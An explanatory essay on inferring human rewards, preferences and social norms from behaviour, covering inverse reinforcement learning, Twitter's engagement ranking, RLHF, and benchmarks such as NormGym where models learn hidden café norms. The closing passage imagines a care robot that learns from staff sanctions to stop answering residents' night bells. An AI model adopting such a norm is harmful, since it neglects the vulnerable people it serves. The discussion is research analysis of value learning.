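*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by giving it a number, the *reward*, for what it does. In chess the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much harder to write down suitable numbers for cleaning a table. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell therefore proposed, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), to work in the other direction and estimate the reward from the behaviour of someone who already acts well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* has three main steps:

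1. Describe the situations a person can be in, what she can do in each, and what is likely to happen next.
2. Assume some way in which she turns rewards into actions, for example that she usually picks the action with the highest total reward in the long run.
3. Search for rewards that would make the observed behaviour likely.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists independently arrived at mathematics very similar to that of inverse reinforcement learning. One reason to estimate rewards instead of copying behaviour is to predict what people will do when circumstances change. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so there was little past variation from which to predict the effect of a lower tax. Researchers estimated what Danish car owners want, simulated tax changes, and found that a lower car tax with a higher fuel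 tax could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to estimate which routes travellers prefer, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

### Many rewards, one dinner

Suppose a cook can serve fish or pork and always serves fish. If she picks whichever has the higher reward, and either one in a tie, then all of these rewards fit:

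| Reward for fish | Reward for pork | What the rewards suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She mildly prefers fish. |
| 10 | 9 | She loves both. |
| 0 | −10 | She can't bear pork. |
| 0 | 0 | She doesn't care. |

If she sometimes serves pork, her record reveals more. Many programs assume that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they choose better options more often but not always. A common formula is:

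P(fish) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T))

Here d is the reward for fish minus the reward for pork, e is about 2.718, and T measures how erratic the cook is. If she serves fish 73 percent of the time, d/T is about 1. She may prefer fish by 1 point with T at 1, or by 2 points with T at 2. The program can calculate how strong her preference is only if it assumes a value for T, and even then it can't determine whether she loves both dishes or hates both.

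More sets of rewards can fit the same behaviour when actions have later consequences. Suppose a woman buys fish and then eats it. One set of rewards gives her 10 points for eating the fish and nothing for buying it. Another gives her 10 for buying it, nothing for eating it, and −10 for letting it go to waste. If we ignore the delay between shopping and dinner, both sets give her 10 points for buying and eating the fish, and 0 for wasting it or not buying any. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can never show which set is correct, because a program can attach any number of points to a situation, such as having fish in the bag, as long as she gains them on entering the situation and loses them on leaving it.

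If a thief starts stealing her fish on the way home, the two sets of rewards predict different behavior. If she only wants to eat the fish, she has no reason to buy any more, but if buying it is rewarding in itself, she will keep buying it. Watching the same person in several environments can therefore rule out some rewards, much as waiting until Christmas can rule out some of the rules that fit twenty Fridays.

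### Goals and mistakes

So far the program has relied on an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions. That assumption can be wrong, because people forget, procrastinate and misjudge. Ben, for example, twice drove towards a bridge he had read was closed, and a program that assumes he was planning well might infer that he likes driving to closed bridges.

The obvious solution is to estimate a person's goals and her mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour doesn't determine both. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's rewards into actions, including all her errors. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The cook who always serves fish could have any of these:

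| Planner | Reward for fish | Reward for pork |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Serves fish whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

In the second row she hates fish and gets it wrong every time. A preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude this one, absurd as it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and all three rows do well because each needs little more than a description of what the cook does. A realistic account of a human being is probably longer, because it has to include her biases in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

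Even if a realistic account of the cook turned out to be short, an account that reversed both what she wants and how she pursues it would be about as short and would fit the same behaviour. Simplicity therefore can't show whether she wants to serve fish or to avoid it, and neither can watching her in more situations. A robot with no further assumptions could do great harm in trying to help her. Whatever it did, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits her behaviour.

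The argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to think the realistic account is longer but don't prove it. But the result about opposites holds in any programming language that can express "reverse both" briefly, as any ordinary one can.

Asking the cook what she wants doesn't avoid the problem by itself, because her answers are also behaviour. A cook who always pursues the opposite of what she wants could say "I like fish" while hating it. To learn from her answer, the program has to assume something like "people usually say what they want when they have no reason to hide it". That assumption is reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

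Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions "normative" and compare the problem to Hume's gap between *is* and *ought*. But what the cook wants is a fact about her, so the problem seems closer to the gap between a family's dinners and the norm it accepts. Their comparison works better if calling something the cook did a mistake means judging that she ought to have planned differently.

### How wrong can the assumptions be?

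Every program of this kind relies on a simplified model of how people choose. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which rewards remain possible under each of the three most common models, and exactly how far a person can depart from each model before the program draws false conclusions. They think some error is unavoidable, since a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology.

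The usual models of how people choose are wrong in known ways. Most programs treat people as discounting the future at a constant rate, but experiments suggest that people give extra weight to the present. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model led to large errors in the estimated reward, though the errors shrank as the model improved. Another study they cite found that mistakes about which options people had can be catastrophic. A program would make this kind of mistake if it failed to account for the local shop selling only fish on Fridays.

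One remedy is to study how people choose in tasks where their goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier research that estimated drivers' skill, given that they don't want to hit obstacles. This helps if people make similar mistakes in other tasks, but someone who drives well may still be bad at saving for retirement.

People may also still be learning what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners whose average loss, compared with acting optimally from the start, eventually shrinks to zero. In general, an observer can discover only which action such a learner likes best in each situation, not how she ranks the others. If the learner is noisily rational, the observer can estimate the whole reward, with an accuracy that depends on how often the learner visits each situation. But to be perfectly noisily rational, a learner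 would already have to know exactly how much each action is worth, which real learners don't.

### When a norm looks like a wish

In the earlier example, everyone on a street paints the front door blue for fear of a mafia boss. If a typical resident prefers red by 1 point and fear of the boss takes 4 points off red, blue is 3 points ahead. With T at 1 in the formula for noisy choices, the resident paints the door blue about 95 percent of the time.

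A program that has no information about the boss will infer that the resident likes blue by 3 points. This estimate fits his past choices perfectly and will keep predicting his choices while the boss is in power. After the police arrest the boss, the program still predicts that the resident will choose blue 95 percent of the time, but the true figure is now about 27 percent. If the program is also designed to help him, it may act on the wrong estimate and order him more blue paint.

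Even a program that has been told about the boss can't infer from the record how much of blue's 3-point lead is due to fear. A resident who likes blue by 2 points and fears the boss by only 1 would have behaved the same way. To separate liking from fear, the program needs data on how much people fear the boss, or on what they paint when he can't find out.

People follow some other norms even when nobody would punish them for breaking them. The grandmother of the Friday family may eat fish when nobody is there to object, so a program that modeled her norm as a taste would predict her dinners correctly. But it would leave out her belief that others should do the same, and so would not predict that she would scold her son. It might also serve her fish on other days, as if she ate it for pleasure.

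### Learning constraints

A program can instead estimate both what people are trying to achieve and what they won't do to achieve it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define this task as using demonstrations of experts' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they follow. In a common version, the program already knows the goal and looks for occasions when people pass up an easier way of reaching it. If commuters are hurrying to a station and all walk around a lawn, the program infers that they may not cross it. These constraints resemble Bossert and Suzumura's list of forbidden choices, except that the program has to infer the list.

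If a program knew that the residents of the street with the blue doors preferred red, it would infer a constraint against red doors. When the boss went to prison, someone could delete the constraint and keep the preference. This improves on treating every choice as a wish, but the program must know the preference beforehand, and it doesn't learn why people respect the constraint. The commuters may be obeying a norm, avoiding a fine or keeping their shoes dry, and each reason would stop applying in different circumstances. A program can also mistake something that never happens for something forbidden, as the newcomer by the dirty river did.

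Several constraints usually fit the same record of choices. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore estimate how probable each candidate is, instead of choosing one, in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. These estimates at least show a user which constraints are uncertain, so that she can ask the commuters about the lawn.

### What people click on and what they say they want

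Social media companies infer users' preferences from their choices on a very large scale. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

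In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They also rated the emotions in each tweet and, for political tweets, whether the author was hostile to the other political side.

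The table compares Twitter's ranking with the latest tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings usually vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small.

| Outcome | Difference under Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors of political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's opposing side, or the reader's own | +0.24 |
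| Readers' feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Readers wanting such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Readers wanting such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Engagement was therefore of some use as a guide, since people liked Twitter's selection very slightly better overall, but it was misleading for politics. Twitter's experiments found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, so they apparently spent some of that time on political tweets they would rather not have seen. They resemble Frankfurt's addict who wishes he didn't want the drug, though their answers don't show how much they minded.

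Milli and her colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly twenty tweets. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political sides.

The simulated feed was less partisan almost entirely because it showed people fewer tweets from their opponents. They also saw less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other side as before. The feed made no significant difference to how they felt about either side. A company that adopted it might make its users' feeds calmer but show them less of what their opponents say. It might also lose advertising revenue if people spent less time on the site.

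The simulation could draw from only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them. With a larger pool, people might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Nobody used the new feed, so the study can't show how people would respond to it over time.

The researchers also tried a variant that put the less hostile tweet first when scores were equal. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. The rule applied only where users' answers showed no preference between the tweets, so the researchers had to supply the judgement that less hostility is better.

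## Learning values from text, ratings and sanctions

Twitter's ranking relied mainly on what users did, but developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely much more on what people say. They first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers and often a list of written principles. Researchers have recently begun to test whether a trained model can also learn a norm during use, from how a group reacts when someone breaks it.

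### What the training data records

Text contains many stated norms, in sermons, etiquette columns and complaints about neighbours. Novels and forum posts also often mention who got told off and why. Text contains much less about norms that people follow without noticing. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Railton, in which two colleagues, deep in conversation, cross a busy campus against a stream of hurrying students and find an appropriate way through without thinking about it. If either of them wrote about that morning, she would probably describe the conversation rather than how they got through the crowd.

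Text also mixes claims about what people do with claims about what they ought to do. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a program that stores the two separately. It treats "People never eat on the bus" as information about how common the behaviour is, and "You should not eat on the bus" as a statement that the behaviour is forbidden. It can therefore record that cheating is both common and forbidden. Language models are not built with this separation, so they have to learn the difference from the way people write.

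Language models learn from ratings through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and a second program learns to predict which one they will choose, usually with the same formula for noisy choices as inverse reinforcement learning. Developers then train the language model to give answers that this program scores highly.

The raters follow instructions, such as to prefer the more helpful or less harmful answer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the raters' choices are therefore judgements about how well an answer meets set criteria, and usually not about what the raters would want for themselves. A rater who thinks the Friday norm is silly may still choose the answer that explains how to cook for a Catholic guest. Her choice is good evidence of how she understands the instructions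 but weak evidence of the norms she accepts. Agreement among a thousand raters who have read the same handbook is also weaker evidence than it looks, like agreement among the parishioners who all remember one sermon.

Written principles are stated norms. In *constitutional AI*, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. The list will leave out any norm its writers would be embarrassed to admit or have never noticed, and a listed principle can exist only on paper, like Geiger's neglected statute. To find out whether a company accepts one of its principles, an investigator would look at what the company does when a model breaks it, for example whether it retrains the model or sells it anyway.

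### Predicting what people call appropriate

Despite these gaps, language models predict some judgements about everyday conduct very well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. A group of 555 Americans had rated how appropriate these were on a scale from 0 to 9, giving about 40 ratings for each scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant's own ratings were as close. Three later models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each came closer than at least 96 percent of the participants.

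This comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked them to predict the average rating but asked people only for their own. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), the same group removed this advantage by asking 320 people to estimate the norms too. The six models they tested still did clearly better than the typical person.

The models tended to make the same mistakes. Participants rated reading in church 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, and two of the later models also predicted too low a rating. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a private activity that disturbs a service. In another example, people rated mumbling at the cinema 4.0, perhaps because it is the least disruptive way to talk during a film, but GPT-4.5 predicted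 1.3.

Models do much worse at predicting how norms differ between countries. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. They checked separately whether the models put societies in the right order and whether they got the size of the differences right. If three societies rate kissing on a bus at −1, 0 and +1, a model that predicts −0.5, 0 and +0.5 gets the order right but halves the differences, while one that predicts +1, 0 and −1 gets their size right but reverses the order.

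On average, the differences the four models predicted were only 43 to 49 percent as large as those in the survey. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, although it was much higher for kissing and flirting. Asking in the local language helped a little. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the researchers named no society, the models' ratings were close to those for the United States.

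Some of the error may come from the survey's sample, because on average students made up 70 percent of each society's participants. But the students' averages were almost identical to those of all participants, and GPT-5 predicted the pattern hardly any better when the researchers asked it about students.

### What a good score leaves out

An average can also hide disagreement within a country. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found that people's judgements of scenarios vary within one country, so a single national answer doesn't represent them well. A model that predicted exactly how appropriate Italians, on average, find eating pork on a Friday could still be wrong about what the Friday family's grandmother will say.

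These surveys can capture norms that people couldn't put into words, since a participant can rate reading in church without being able to state a rule about it. But researchers have to think of each behaviour first, so 555 scenarios wouldn't reveal that a village objects to hanging out washing on Sundays unless one of them covered it. A short phrase may also leave out details of the situation that matter. *Where Norms and References Collide* tests whether models can use norms to work out which object somebody means during chores such as cleaning and tidying. If a host asks a robot for "the cup", for example, she probably doesn't mean the one her guest is drinking from.

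Appropriateness ratings don't measure enforcement either. Two villages could give Sunday washing the same rating, even if people in one only sigh at it and people in the other stop speaking to the household. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang, Cristina Bicchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 stories about breaches to test whether models can predict what happens next. They varied the offender's gender and how well the onlooker knew the offender, and asked people how the offender and the onlookers would feel and whether an onlooker would step in. Some groups also punish people who fail to punish. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) includes stories in which a bystander rebukes both the offender and the other bystanders who said nothing.

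A model can predict a norm without following it, just as someone who has drifted from the Church can still predict what its members will condemn. So someone has to watch what an assistant built on the model does.

### Norms or preferences as the target

Developers often describe training on ratings as a way of making models do what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong aim for a general assistant. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

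1. People form their preferences from reasons, values and norms, and those preferences vary with the context and change over time.
2. What someone preferred in one context therefore doesn't settle what an assistant should do for her in another, or after she has changed.
3. Some preferences are also unacceptable, and others are the product of oppressive or addictive surroundings.
4. An assistant therefore needs some other standard, and the best candidate is the set of norms suited to its role, which the people affected should agree on.

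They don't object to learning preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh price against quality. For a general assistant, they propose the ideal of a *good assistant*, which would not assume that it knows what a person values and would help her with a hard choice without pretending that one option is obviously better. If the father of the Friday family asked it to plan a dinner, it might ask whether he is keeping Fridays, and it would not order pork just because he usually eats it.

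Some evidence suggests that people hold machines to different standards than they hold other people to. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated the appropriateness of various ways of splitting money with a stranger, chosen either by a person or by a language model acting for a person. They rated the same splits as less appropriate when the model chose them, and the difference was larger for stingy splits than for generous ones. A program that learned only how people judge one another would miss this difference.

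A defender of preferences can reply that the norms of a role also come from what people want. When the people affected negotiate over what a good assistant does, each will push for the rules she prefers. The defender can also replace actual preferences with informed ones, those a person would have if she knew more and had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this would help when someone is still learning what she likes. They doubt that it helps when her values themselves change, because neither the old values nor the new ones need be better informed.

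The defender's strongest point is that norms can be as bad as preferences. White Missourians in the 1840s had clear norms about the role of a slave, and an assistant that learned them accurately would have helped to return Jim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, and answer that the norms have to be ones that everyone affected could agree to, which rules out slavery. But then a machine can't identify the right norms just by learning which ones people accept, because people's acceptance of a norm doesn't show that everyone would agree to it after a fair discussion.

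They seem right about what the ratings measure, and right that a good assistant sometimes shouldn't do what its user wants. But preferences still matter within a role. A good travel agent follows the norms of her trade and also books the window seat her client likes.

### NormGym: a café with a secret rule

Even if everyone agreed on the norms for an assistant's role, the assistant would still run into unwritten local norms. Li and colleagues built NormGym (November 2026) to test whether a model can learn such norms from what happens around it. They compare the situation to a new employee's first day at a care home, where nobody explains how residents line up for snacks.

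The model controls a newcomer in a simple simulated café with several other figures. It has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The others follow a hidden norm, one of 50 that the researchers invented:

| Kind of norm | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door. |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row. |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue must zigzag away from the counter. |
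| Allocation | 11 | People in orange shirts sit at the top left, those in green at the bottom left and those in blue at the bottom right. |

Anyone can break the norm, but everyone then sees a red X on the offender. The newcomer gains 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each breach, so one breach cancels everything it can earn from the task. For 200 steps it moves around, watches the others and writes down its current guess about the norm. At least one other figure doesn't know the norm either, so there are breaches to observe.

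The researchers then keep the model's last guess fixed and test it in new episodes, three in the café and three in another place such as a library. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The model succeeds only if it completes the task without ever breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Goals reached | Success in the café | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
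| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 88% | 88% |

Four smaller models hardly ever succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when it was told the norm (fourth row), so when it wasn't told, it mostly failed because it hadn't worked the norm out. The human figure overstates how well people typically do, because it includes only the best of about four people for each of 25 norms.

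The models' guesses improved mostly in the first 50 steps. They improved most after the newcomer itself had been punished, less after it saw somebody else punished, and hardly at all after it watched others comply. Most human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own breaches. This matters outside the café, since an employee who learned only from her own mistakes would have to offend people to learn what they object to. But the design may explain part of the difference, because the prompt described the model's own punishments in words, while punishments of others appeared mainly as marks in the picture.

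Successful models also inferred norms that didn't exist, as the Bayesian newcomer by the dirty river did. Claude Opus 5's final guesses often contained four or more rules, and 43 percent of all its rules had no basis in the real norm or the task. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends left but added a required exit route and areas to avoid.

Li and colleagues also gave a small model extra training on some of the norms and tested it on other norms of the same kind. Its success rate rose from 0 to 13.7 percent, but watching others still barely improved its guesses.

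### Reading the Room: a debate with a password

*Reading the Room*, from October 2026, replaces movement with conversation. Wynn and colleagues had a small newcomer model answer difficult multiple-choice questions alongside two other models. The other two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise they replied "No response." The 48 norms included adding a smiley, using the word "true" exactly twice, and writing "drendal" instead of "and".

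Memory of earlier conversations was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norms, even when the newcomer was a version of Claude Sonnet. So a second model, the helper, read the transcripts and edited the newcomer's messages to fit in. The simplest of four helper designs just rewrote each message to match the transcripts. Another first put the norm into words, a third compared accepted messages with rejected ones, and the fourth also estimated what each of the other models believed the norm to be. Helpers did best with norms that needed a small addition, such as a symbol, and badly with those that needed an exact count.

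Next, the researchers gave the other models personal habits that nobody enforced, such as adding a star or using the word "side". The helpers copied these too, and the better a helper followed the real norm, the more habits it tended to copy. One helper correctly found that messages had to contain a lightning bolt, but thought they also needed a star, "side" and the invented word "velmish". Helpers designed to take rejections into account copied somewhat less.

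Copying a star has no downside, so it could be a sensible precaution for someone who can't tell which part of a message matters. To test this, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and chose habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. Both the newcomer and the helper knew about the limit. In earlier research, children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside. In Wynn and colleagues' test, accuracy and adherence to the norm both fell for most combinations of model and design, and by more than half with the strongest helper, Gemma 4 31B. The researchers conclude that the helpers kept copying, because those that had copied most also had the largest drops.

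### Why one study found copying and the other didn't

Li and colleagues ran a similar check and got a different result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other figures an irrelevant habit, such as always using the same door or pausing after every step. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time with six of the eight, and it never treated the habit as the norm. With one of the other two, however, it inferred rules about queueing from the pauses and missed the real rule about a door.

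| | NormGym | *Reading the Room* |
|---|---|---|
| Model that had to find the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano |
| Who had the habit | All the other figures | Individual models |
| What a sanction revealed | Who broke the norm, and at which step | Only that something in the message was wrong |
| Cost of copying | A detour or a delay | Usually nothing, until the word limit |

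The most obvious explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol is much more capable than the helpers. Its test was also easier, because the researchers chose norms it had already mastered. In the café, a red X marks a single move, while a refused message could be wrong in dozens of ways.

The instructions differed as well. The simplest helper had to make messages "consistent with the communication patterns observed", which is close to an instruction to imitate. The helper that only summarised successful conversations never compared them with failed ones, so it had little evidence for telling a rule from a habit. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the helpers that did make the comparison also copied. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate, and the smaller models in the café with the added habits, would show how much depends on the model.

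Neither study tested the strongest public models of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The 55.3 percent figure is for Claude Opus 5, and current models may do much better.

### Why the norms are silly

Both research groups chose arbitrary norms so that a model couldn't succeed by recalling its training data. If the hidden norm were queuing in a straight line, a model could follow it without learning anything from the café. Real groups also have many arbitrary norms, such as those about clothes and greetings, and enforce them as seriously as any others.

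But people who join a group normally use what they already know. An investigator who sees empty washing lines on a Sunday thinks of the Sabbath. The models seem strongest in this kind of background knowledge, at least for the United States, but tests with arbitrary norms deliberately make it useless. A model that does badly in the café might still quickly learn the customs of an ordinary office, and one that does well in the café might wrongly assume that an office in Algiers works like one in Ohio.

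The sanctions are also simpler than real ones. In the café, a red X appears after every breach and at no other time. The grandmother lets some breaches pass, and sometimes scolds the father because she dislikes his cooking. Nobody in either test forgives an offender, enforces a norm insincerely or lacks the standing to object, and the norm never changes. A model could learn to treat every punishment as proof of a norm. That rule would work perfectly in NormGym but fail in Athens, where people punished generous players.

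Arbitrary norms also don't raise the question of whether to comply. A zigzag queue harms no one, so the best newcomer is the one that conforms. But a care robot might join a home where the staff ignore residents who ring the bell at night and frown at any colleague who answers. A robot that was very good at learning from sanctions would soon stop answering too.
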